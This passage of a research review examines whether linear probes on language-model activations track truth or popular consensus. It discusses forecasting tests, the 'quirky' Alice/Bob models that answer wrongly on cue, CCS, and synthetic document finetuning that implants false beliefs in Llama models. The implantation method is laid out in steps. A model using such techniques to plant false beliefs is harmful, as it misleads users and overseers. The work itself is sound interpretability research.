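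Selecting the 100 events by outcome penalises the probe for lacking evidence that did not exist when the crowd made its forecasts. Selecting misconceptions does not cause this problem when the model has evidence that they are false. For example, a model may have read about experiments on goldfish memory.

The remedy is to keep every question and test whether the probe's probability q helps to predict outcomes once the crowd's probability c is known. A researcher can fit

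log-odds of the event = a + b·L(c) + d·L(q), where L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If d is zero, the probe adds nothing to the crowd's forecast. If d is positive, it contains information that the crowd's probability lacks.

Suppose the probe gives 40 of the 100 events a probability of 50% and the other 60 about 17%. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 happen, the probe has found a real difference between events that the crowd rated equally. Its Brier score is about 0.18, compared with the crowd's 0.21. Detecting smaller differences takes more questions. If the true rates in the two groups were 35% and 27%, it would take about 560 questions for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

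A positive d is evidence against a pure consensus probe only if the model had no later information than the crowd. If the crowd's forecast dates from March and the model's training text runs to June, the probe may do better because the model saw three more months of news. If the event itself happened before the cutoff, the question may test only memory, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The probe should also be trained on ordinary true and false statements, because a probe trained on forecasting outcomes could learn to combine clues that predict those outcomes without finding a truth direction.

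A d of zero does not show that the probe follows people's opinions, since the model and the crowd may have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

### Machine forecasters compared with crowds

The test is more promising if models forecast about as well as crowds do. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2022, language models were far worse than human experts. By 2024, one system that searched for news came close to the combined forecast of competitive forecasters, and a group of models matched the accuracy of a human crowd. Sarfati and colleagues write that models trained for forecasting can now "rival or surpass human forecasters" on prediction markets and open-ended questions. Some of them work at Eternis, which built the main model they tested, so independent comparisons would be better evidence.

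In their own experiments, they trained probes to predict whether that model's forecast would prove correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.756, almost the same as the 0.758 for the model's stated confidence. The probe was better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The activations therefore contain a more accurate estimate of the model's chance of being right than its stated confidence. But these probes only assess the model's answer, and comparing them with consensus would also require a crowd probability for each question.

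The model was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 26–33% of the time when they didn't. A researcher who gives a model articles must therefore check their dates as carefully as those of the training text.

### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

The three-way probe from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad has a separate label, "neither", for statements on which the model has no evidence, such as a claim about which ship hit the Baltimore bridge. They define truth relative to the model's information K. A statement φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) is above one threshold, false if the probability of its denial is above another, and "neither" otherwise.

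The "neither" statements use invented names. The city dataset includes "The city of Mâcon is located in France" (true), "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" (false) and "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" (neither). The other two datasets cover medicines and word definitions, and all three include negated statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a program generates such names from the letter pairs in real ones. Checks against a geographical database and the web then remove places that exist.

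The three-way probe uses the activations at every token, because the truth signal may not be strongest at the last one. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", there is nothing to judge until "Latvia". Training has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier to whole statements, on the assumption that at least one token in each positive example carries the signal.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens from the part that completes the claim as positive examples, and treat all other tokens as negative.
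3. Fit a new linear classifier to these individual tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for true, false and "neither" statements, separating each group from the rest. They rescale the three scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃ and convert them to probabilities with p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). They then apply conformal prediction, which uses held-out statements to produce sets of labels that contain the correct one at a chosen rate. A set with two labels means that the probe's classification is uncertain.

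In models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, this probe transferred better to new subjects than the two-way probes. The two-way probes could abstain, which counted as "neither", but they still often confidently labelled the invented claims true or false.

Suppose, for example, that each activation vector has two numbers, one for how strongly the model's information supports the statement and one for how unfamiliar the statement is. True training statements average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 1), because false statements combine names that seldom appear together. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction θ = (2, −1), and the midpoint between the averages is (0, 0.5).

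| Statement | Support | Unfamiliarity | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical true statement | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Typical false statement | −1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Statement with invented names | 0 | 6 | −5.5 |

The invented claim gets a lower score than a real falsehood, although the model has no evidence against it. Many truths that few people believe are also obscure, so in any test that uses them, a probe could score them low because they are unfamiliar, which would look like a consensus effect. A three-way probe could identify the unfamiliar statements so that the researcher could analyse them separately.

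The third label, "neither", may partly measure how strange the names are. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements containing invented names with familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They retrained the probe with one kind or the other labelled "true" and counted how many factually true statements it then stopped classifying as true. In a parallel test, they put the statements in the model's prompt. Across 21 models, the statements with invented names generally caused more of these reversals than the fiction did, especially in the prompting test.

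Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest events after the cutoff as a more natural source of "neither" statements. The result of a match between two famous football clubs would be a good example because the names are familiar but the model has no evidence of the score. If the three-way probe labels both the correct result and an equally plausible wrong one "neither", it is probably detecting a lack of evidence rather than unfamiliar names.

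## Invented speakers with assigned errors: the Alice and Bob models

To test a model with real people's beliefs, a researcher has to estimate what people think and check separately whether the model has the right answer. Inventing a speaker makes both tasks easier. The researcher chooses which errors the speaker makes and trains a model to reproduce them, so every statement has exact labels for whether it is true and whether the speaker believes it.

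In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) invented two speakers, Alice and Bob. They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and gave each question two labels, one correct and one that follows a systematic error. They then fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. The resulting 96 "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make the error when it contained the name Bob.

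### Bob's errors

In the addition dataset, the prompt shows a completed sum and a character's name, and the model answers "True" or "False". Alice accepts the correct sum, while Bob accepts only the sum whose first digit is one too high.

| Statement | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 + 46 = 77 | true | false |
| 31 + 46 = 87 | false | true |
| 31 + 46 = 79 | false | false |

The last statement is a distractor, which Mallen and colleagues made by replacing a random digit. Bob never accepts a correct sum, so the true-believed cell is empty. A probe could therefore get some of these items right just by rejecting whatever Bob accepts.

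In other datasets, Bob's mistakes are more like those people make. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it is in the eastern hemisphere. He judges a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. In the capitals dataset, he assumes the largest city in a region is its capital, the same error as with Istanbul and Philadelphia.

### Scoring only the disagreements

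In prompts with Alice, the correct answer is also the answer that the model has learned to output, so a probe trained on these prompts may have learned to detect either one. Prompts with Bob distinguish the two, because the model outputs his mistakes there.

Mallen and colleagues tested whether a probe follows Alice's answers or Bob's by scoring it on the statements where the two disagree. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranks every statement Alice accepts above every statement Bob accepts, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means that it favours neither.

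Including the other items would make this scale harder to interpret. Suppose that Bob accepts half of the false sums and the other half are distractors, which he rejects. A probe that follows Bob perfectly ranks every true sum below the false sums he accepts and ties it with the distractors. Its AUROC against the truth is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25. The same probe would score higher still on datasets where Alice and Bob agree more often.

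### What the probes recovered

On the disagreement items, probes trained in Alice's contexts mostly continued to give her answers in Bob's contexts, even though the model's output was Bob's. To measure how much of the correct information a probe recovered, Mallen and colleagues calculated

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts but scored against the truth. The average floor is 0.53, not 0, because these figures use all the items. The average ceiling is 0.89. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. This probe was a logistic regression on contrast pairs, in which the same prompt ends once with each possible answer.

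A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's items for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. For addition, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number. This test resembles a situation where people can check answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

| Method | Training items | Gap recovered on Bob's hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy items | 75% |
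| Difference in means | Alice's easy items | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy items | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy items | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | all contexts | 36% |
| CCS | all contexts | 15% |

CCS and PCA find a direction without labels, so they could in principle learn from Bob's hard items. Training on those items made them much worse, even though Mallen and colleagues used Alice's labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". In the mixed data, the correct answer often differs from the answer the model is about to output, and nothing in a method without labels favors the correct one. When Mallen and colleagues trained these methods only on Alice's items, they were in effect already using the information that Alice is right.

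The results also depend on the layer. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore compared how far each layer's AUROC rose above 0.5 on the kind of item used in training, and chose the earliest layer to reach 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scored 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts.

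Varying the wording of prompts had little effect on the best probe but a large effect on the methods that don't use labels. In Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt format with ten or more different ones. The best probe then recovered 83% of the gap on Bob's hard items, down from 87%, while CCS fell from 67% to about zero. In a version where every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52%.

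In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, a language model that uses a compressed running memory instead of a transformer's attention. Probes trained on Alice's answers again recovered the correct answers in Bob's contexts, and the methods without labels again did worse when trained on all contexts. The finding is therefore not specific to transformers, but it could still depend on the kinds of error Bob makes, because Paulo and colleagues used the same datasets.

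### What Bob can stand for

*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that linear probes can recover correct answers when a model's outputs are wrong. The experiments support this, but they are much weaker evidence that the probes track truth rather than consensus. Anyone who can add agrees with Alice about 31 + 46, so her labels match both the truth and public opinion. The statements on which she and Bob disagree are conflict items only if Bob's opinion counts as the consensus. They are agreement items for everyone else, so a probe that follows public opinion would pass.

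Mallen and colleagues considered a "chameleon hypothesis" that would explain this result. A model might represent the truth, or the views of "some typical persona(s)", in every context, and adjust only its output to suit the character in the prompt. They suggest this could happen because a few personas account for much of the knowledge in the training text. If the typical persona is an ordinary educated writer, a probe that finds its views will reject Bob's arithmetic but accept any misconception that such writers share.

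The capitals dataset comes closer to testing a popular belief, but the measure is unreliable there. On hard items, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so small errors in either produced meaningless percentages, such as −103% for the best probe. Mallen and colleagues attribute the narrow gap to the models' difficulty learning Bob's errors. The gap may also be narrow because a region's largest city is often its capital, so Bob's rule gives many correct answers.

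The capitals prompts are also ambiguous. Like the prompts in three other datasets, they have the form "Does Bob think that..." followed by the claim. If Bob thinks the largest city is the capital and the claim says the same, "yes" is an accurate report of his belief. A probe that gives Alice's label is then giving the answer to a different question. The addition prompts avoid most of this ambiguity because they do not ask what Bob thinks.

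Bob's name also marks exactly when the model should be wrong. Mallen and colleagues could detect the switch from Alice to Bob from the activations alone. They recorded the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy items, then measured how far new items lay from this pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard items from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without any examples from Bob. A common misconception has no such marker. The human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues uses the same procedure on every question, and its answers are wrong only where people are wrong. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments do not cover this kind of model.

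In exchange, the design removes much of the uncertainty about what the model has learned. When a probe fails, the design can show that the activations contained the information it needed, which few tests with real misconceptions can do. A probe trained with correct labels directly on Bob's contexts had an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard items, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's contexts, so the information was present even as the model gave Bob's answer.

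Fine-tuning on a single narrow task may have made that information unusually easy to find. Mallen and colleagues warn that information about the two characters did not have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. They think it implausible that, in most contexts, a normal model represents what Jennifer Aniston believes. A normal model is more likely to represent the views of a large part of the public, because those views help to predict far more text.

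### Why consistency cannot single out truth

CCS relies on consistency between a statement and its denial, which any yes-or-no feature can satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues also proved a result that bears directly on consensus: any probe's answers can be reversed on any chosen set of questions without changing the loss.

Suppose a truth probe gives 0.9 to the text that ends in "yes" and 0.1 to the text that ends in "no". The two values add up to one, so the first term of the loss is zero, and the second is 0.1² = 0.01. Swapping the two values leaves both terms the same. If one swaps them on exactly the questions that the public gets wrong, the result is a perfect consensus probe with the same loss as the truth probe. (For less symmetrical values, the proof requires a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

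The proof shows that such a probe exists as a mathematical function, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training will find it. In the experiment with the character who misclassifies companies, some CCS probes matched her answer and others matched the correct one, while PCA and another clustering method mostly matched the correct answer.

In the film-review experiment, the probes predicted an invented expert's verdict. The prompt also stated that everyone agreed with her and that "they always copy her answers", so her opinion was the consensus of the imagined world. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result with T5-FLAN-XXL, a model tuned to follow instructions.

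Farquhar and colleagues found little evidence that the consistency condition had much effect. CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent, although PCA has no such condition. On TruthfulQA, methods that use no labels were more accurate in Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths. A researcher who already knows the answers can choose that prompt, but the loss does not favour it.

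More consistency conditions would catch some false beliefs, including Bob's. By his rule, 3 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 20 = 38, but 4 + 20 = 34 and 3 + 34 = 47. He gets two different totals for 3 + 4 + 20, depending on which numbers he adds first. A method that required the totals to match would rule him out. But Farquhar and colleagues expect that features for other people's beliefs will generally satisfy the same conditions as knowledge. The physicists of 1882, for instance, had a largely consistent theory of the aether, and a false theory that well developed may pass every consistency test.

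### Truthful and untruthful sources

Researchers added Bob to models that had already learned from a large amount of human text. If they instead train a small model from scratch, they can decide what every source in its training text believes. Joshi, Rando and colleagues used this approach in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) to study how a model could learn to separate truth from falsehood without labels. They suspected that models group sources that tend to be right, and they call such a group a truthful persona. They define "truthful" as consistent with what most experts in a field accept, so their definition itself refers to a consensus.

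Their artificial text consists of equations written by four agents, A, B, C and D. Each equation names its agent and uses an invented operator with two possible meanings. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it means addition and 1 if it means subtraction. Joshi and colleagues randomly chose one meaning to be the true one. In one version, A and B use the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while C and D use it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each agent is truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent is reliable in general.

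Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on each version. They trained a probe on the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the model's answer would be true, using half of the operators for training and the other half for testing. With 8 to 20 operators, the probe always did better when the text contained a reliable pair of agents. Without such a pair, its results also varied more between runs.

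This supports the idea that a model can learn a general feature for reliable sources, but the feature need not have anything to do with truth. Joshi and colleagues chose the true meanings at random and made the two pairs mirror images of each other, so the training text would have looked the same if they had called C and D the truthful agents. The probe detects which pair the speaker belongs to. There is also no majority for it to detect, because two agents are on each side.

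Another of their experiments tested whether the model computes only the answer it gives. They used seven agents and evaluated the probes on an operator that four of them had never used in training. One probe recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and another recovered the false answer 79–96% of the time, whichever of the four was named. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were correct at most 48% of the time. The model therefore seems to compute both answers and then select one based on which agent is named.

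The quirky models gave a similar result. Probes trained on Bob's labels did not simply follow the model's output when tested in Alice's contexts. If a model stores both a true answer and a popular one, a linear probe may be able to read either.

Joshi and colleagues looked for the same grouping in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model. Fine-tuning it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its share of truthful answers on the remaining questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the improvement may therefore come from patterns in TruthfulQA's wording, such as its many negative answers.

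### Scattered errors

Joshi and colleagues named the agent in every equation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows that a truth direction can develop without any names. Its artificial text consists of pairs of facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with their nationality. With probability ρ, both facts are correct. Otherwise, the text gives a random answer for each. A model that notices that the first fact is wrong can expect the second to be wrong too, and so predict the text better. With many possible answers, the saving in bits is

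H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving is one bit per pair when half the pairs are correct, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The smaller saving was still enough for a one-layer transformer to learn a direction that separates true from false. With ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps, and the direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

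The paper explains how this direction can arise in a simplified version of the model. After reading a subject x and an answer y, the model adds four vectors:

−e(x) + e(the subject to which y belongs) + u(the remembered answer for x) − u(y)

Here e stands for subjects and u for answers, and all weights are set to 1. If y is the remembered answer, the two e terms cancel and so do the two u terms, leaving a vector of length zero. If y is a different answer, nothing cancels, and the sum of the four perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 2. The next step rescales the model's whole activation vector to a fixed length, which turns this difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

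The truth signal in this model is therefore a comparison between the text and the answer the model has memorised, which is the most frequent one. Because the errors are random, the most frequent answer can be the true one even when most statements are false. With 512 possible answers and 10% of pairs correct, the right answer appears about 10% of the time, and each wrong one appears less than 0.2% of the time. If most of the errors gave the same wrong answer, as they do with a popular misconception, the model would memorise the misconception and mark the correction as false.

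Larger models show some signs of the same behaviour. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer to a question about someone's language a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. There is less evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. The paper finds that "certain-false" events occur together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance, but this label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, rather than false claims by the writer.

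### Shared errors and false majorities

A popular misconception is the same error repeated by many people. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared such shared errors with scattered ones. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on maths problems that each appeared with both a correct and an incorrect solution. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they all followed one false rule.

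The obvious way to test such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This comparison is misleading when errors are scattered. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half over ten wrong ones, each wrong solution gets 5%. The correct one wins every comparison, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text. Krestnikov therefore measured

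correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)).

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50% when each problem has one correct and one incorrect solution. The table shows the results for models with 86 million parameters.

| Errors in the training text | Share expected from frequency | Measured correct share |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per correct solution | 50% | 56.3% |
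| Two random errors per correct solution | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Four random errors per correct solution | 20% | 36.1% |
| One error by a shared rule per correct solution | 50% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the model preferred the correct solution more often than its frequency would predict, even when errors outnumbered it four to one. On a stricter set of problems, the first figure was 59.0%. With a shared false rule, the correct solution had no advantage, and it fell slightly below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the correct one, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons at a ratio of 60 to 40, and in 90% at 80 to 20. These comparisons are fair because a single rule gives only one wrong solution per problem.

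The pattern was similar in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46–49% of comparisons. Consistent replacement preserves most of the logical relations between statements, so the altered text is also a false system that would be hard to detect with consistency checks.

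The evidence is limited to one author's preprint and to models with at most about 3 billion parameters. The models did slightly favor the correct solution over one other false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov does not know why. He originally proposed that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but his controls did not support this, and he now treats the idea only as motivation.

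Krestnikov also measured only the probabilities that the models gave to solutions, not their activations. A model that favours the majority's answer in its output might still represent the correct one, as the quirky models do when they answer as Bob. In his setting, however, nothing else decides between the two competing rules, so a direct translator for a model trained mostly on the false rule might reasonably report the false answer.

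### A false majority with evidence against it

A better test would give the model independent evidence of the truth. Suppose the training text contains sums by many unnamed writers. Most of them add correctly when the first number is odd but follow Bob's rule when it is even. The text also contains tallies in which someone counts 32 strokes, then 46 more, and always reaches 78. To predict both kinds of text, the model has to learn correct addition as well as the majority's error.

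| | Most writers accept | Most writers reject |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 31 + 46 = 77 | 32 + 46 = 78 |
| **False** | 32 + 46 = 88 | 31 + 46 = 87 |

These statements fill all four cells and have the same form. A researcher could train a probe only on sums that start with an odd number, where the majority is right, and test it on the others. Training several models, with the proportion of writers who make the error varying from 10% to 90%, would show whether the majority matters. A truth probe's scores should stay about the same across these models, while a consensus probe's scores should reverse at around 50%.

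If the scores did reverse, the researcher would still have to check that the model had connected the tallies with the written sums. A small model might learn the two separately, and its best conclusion about a written sum would then be the majority's answer. One check is to put a written sum before a tally in the same text. If the model predicts a final count of 78 after reading "32 + 46 = 88", the false claim has at least not overridden its counting.

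## Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning gives researchers some of the control over a large existing model that they have over a small model trained from scratch. The researcher chooses a claim, has a language model write thousands of documents that assume it is true, and trains the large model further on those documents. If the training works, the model comes to treat the claim as fact, and the researcher has a copy of every document that produced the change.

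### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one claim per copy of the model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Describe a world in which the claim is true. The description takes several paragraphs and covers background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, it would have to explain whether a year on Earth still had the same length.
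2. Generate varied documents from the description. A language model proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and ideas for each type. It then writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, and revises them.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document, and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining, but without scoring its predictions of the tag.

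The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, it did just as well on direct questions about the claim but used the claim less when reasoning about related subjects.

They sorted the claims into four classes by how strongly each one conflicts with what the model has already learned.

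| Class | Example of a false claim | What the original training text contains |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. | nothing about the event |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022. | reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
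| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | basic science that contradicts the claim |

Another egregious claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The trained models used most of these claims in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing software for a smart oven. They also maintained most of the claims when told that their training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the claims for four turns. The egregious claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

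### What a standard truth probe reports

Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the edited model's activations for 200 true and false statements about which category a real company, artist or plant belongs to. They checked that the probe also worked on Marks and Tegmark's datasets, then tested it on two-choice questions about each implanted claim, such as whether gravity follows an inverse square or an inverse cube law.

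A question counted as reversed only if the probe labeled the implanted answer true and the original answer false. A probe that labeled each answer independently at random would reverse a quarter of the questions. The actual probe reversed most questions in every class except the egregious one.

A system prompt asserting the claim, without any training, also produced high reversal rates. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, which Slocum and colleagues take as a sign that the models still had the information that it was false. If so, the probe responds to what the model has just read as well as to what it has durably learned.

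The post-cutoff results are also hard to interpret, because the false versions may have seemed plausible from the start. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted the claim that they had not happened. In the behavioural tests, the unmodified model already tended to favour these false versions. A probe might therefore classify a false version as true even if the model had not been trained on the synthetic documents.

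### Adversarial probes and true implants

A standard probe shows whether an implanted falsehood resembles a truth along one direction, but the two might differ along another. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to recognise implanted falsehoods as false. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics with no implant. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one.

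These adversarial probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed every post-cutoff claim and three of the five pre-cutoff ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the most plausible implants are linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. Strictly, the test shows only that a direction learned from the other 59 topics did not transfer to these claims. The post-cutoff claims could also escape detection because the model has no information about what really happened, so its activations contain nothing that contradicts the implant.

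The training set needs the 20 true implants because without them every implanted claim in it would be false, and a probe could succeed by detecting which claims came from the synthetic documents. Suppose that m is 1 if the model accepts a statement and −1 if it rejects it, and i is 1 if the synthetic documents assert the statement and 0 otherwise. A probe that labels a statement true when m − 2i is positive would label every implanted claim false.

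| Statement | m | i | m − 2i | Probe's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true |
| Ordinary falsehood | −1 | 0 | −1 | false | false |
| Implanted falsehood | 1 | 1 | −1 | false | false |
| Implanted truth | 1 | 1 | −1 | false | true |

This probe only combines what the model accepts with where the claim came from. Without the last row, the implanted truths, it would seem to have found a truth that the model represents despite its training. Implanted truths have the same two features as implanted falsehoods but the opposite label, so the probe has to find some other difference to separate them.

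Slocum and colleagues also trained the probes without the true implants. These probes detected the five pre-cutoff falsehoods better, but two still largely passed as true, as did all the post-cutoff claims. Synthetic training therefore leaves a signal that a probe will use unless its training discourages this.

Even when true facts are implanted alongside false ones, the false implants usually contradict the earlier training text, while the true ones may only confirm it. A probe could separate the two by detecting this contradiction instead of falsehood. Such a probe would label as false a true implant that corrected an error in the earlier text. A stronger control would include true implants that contradict the earlier text, such as the name of a new pope.

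### What the adversarial probe detected

Slocum and colleagues compared an adversarial probe's direction with features from a sparse autoencoder to see what distinguishes the implanted falsehoods. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, which people interpret by reading the texts that activate them most. The researchers examined the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe.

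Some features were what one would expect of a truth probe. For example, a feature for false statements about geography and history lowered the score. But a feature for hypothetical scenarios, such as how long a snail would take to crawl round the moon, also lowered it. Features for "normalness" raised the score. One responded to statistically typical data, and another to cautious or traditional choices.

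The normalness features may reflect the style of the documents. Words that express surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in web text, presumably because a writer presenting an odd claim tends to call it unexpected. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference. If it did, it detected some implanted facts because of how the documents introduced them, whether or not the model still represented them as false.

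Such a probe would also do badly on the conflict items in earlier sections, because a score that rises with normalness would tend to be too low for surprising truths. Another feature responded to conspiracy theories and other claims that people discuss widely without good evidence. This resembles the "known myth" feature described for popular misconceptions. However, the researchers interpreted these features by hand, and a feature's alignment with the probe doesn't show how much it contributed to the probe's classifications.

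### Traces of narrow finetuning

A model trained on documents about a single subject also changes when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after this kind of training, including 20 with facts implanted by synthetic documents. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 unrelated texts and calculated

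δ_j = (finetuned activation at token j) − (original activation at token j)

for the first five tokens, at a middle layer. They then averaged δ_j over the texts and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with cooking. An AI agent with access to these results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models.

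A constant trace of this kind means that finetuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, which changes a truth probe's score for each statement from θ·x to θ·x + θ·δ. All the scores move by the same amount, so their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, although a fixed cut-off between true and false may now be in the wrong place. A trace that is stronger for statements about the implanted subject is more serious because it changes the ranking.

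Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases it also weakened the implant. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages when they implanted single claims, but left them out of the model with 40 implants to save computation. The traces available to the adversarial probes may therefore have been clearer than those the usual procedure leaves. Although the 40 implants cover different topics, their documents still share the style of the model that wrote them.

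A model may be able to identify an implanted fact without representing it as false. Slocum and colleagues told some models that they had recently learned something false, told others that they had recently learned something true, and asked them to identify it. The models mentioned the subject of the implanted fact about equally often in both cases, so they were probably responding to how prominent it had become.

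### Testimony and truth

A direct translator might give an implanted falsehood a high score, because the 40,000 documents supporting it are the model's newest evidence and include everything needed to make it believable. The falsehood may therefore be a weaker conflict item than it seems, even though the documents clearly contradict the real world.

The documents also change what the model has read about other people's beliefs. They give 450°F as the right temperature for a cake and present it as the standard among professional bakers. In the world they describe, the claim is both true and accepted by experts, which makes it an agreement item. A truth probe and a probe for expert opinion should both score it higher after training.

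An implant therefore shows whether testimony, meaning what other people assert, can change the truth score. It can't show whether the model can represent how things are when testimony is wrong, because the synthetic documents contain no independent evidence about the claim. The only such evidence is in the original training text, which the finetuning is designed to override.

The quality of the source also has surprisingly little effect on whether the models accept a claim. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the models accepted the claims about equally often. In another test, each document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning reduced acceptance of egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. These results come from the models'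 answers, not from probes. They suggest that repetition can change what a model accepts even when a careful reader would discount the source.

### Documents that contradict the records

Synthetic documents can also set testimony against independent evidence, as the tallies did for the written sums. Suppose a researcher invents several hundred lakes and writes two kinds of document about them. In guidebooks, articles and letters, the writers state which of two lakes is deeper. In logs, surveyors record the depth of one lake at a time and never compare lakes.

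In one pair, Lake Orrin is logged at about 60 metres deep and Lake Tesk at about 40, and the guidebooks correctly describe Orrin as deeper. Lakes Marn and Sull, another pair, are also logged at about 60 and 40 metres respectively, but the guidebooks describe Sull as deeper.

| | Guidebooks assert | Guidebooks deny |
|---|---|---|
| **True by the logs** | "Lake Orrin is deeper than Lake Tesk." | "Lake Marn is deeper than Lake Sull." |
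| **False by the logs** | "Lake Sull is deeper than Lake Marn." | "Lake Tesk is deeper than Lake Orrin." |

All four statements have the same form and concern equally unfamiliar places. The true and false ones also come from the same synthetic documents, so the probe cannot separate them by detecting traces of finetuning. The researcher should train the probe on ordinary facts and keep words such as "surprisingly" out of the guidebooks.

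Training a second copy of the model would make the comparison even cleaner. The guidebooks stay the same, but the two lakes in each pair swap depths in the logs. The effect of the records on a statement's score s is then

R = s(logs support the statement) − s(logs contradict it).

The sentence and the testimony are identical in both copies, so neither can account for R. A probe that only follows what the guidebooks assert would have an average R of about zero. Swapping the guidebooks' claims while keeping the logs fixed would measure the effect of testimony in the same way.

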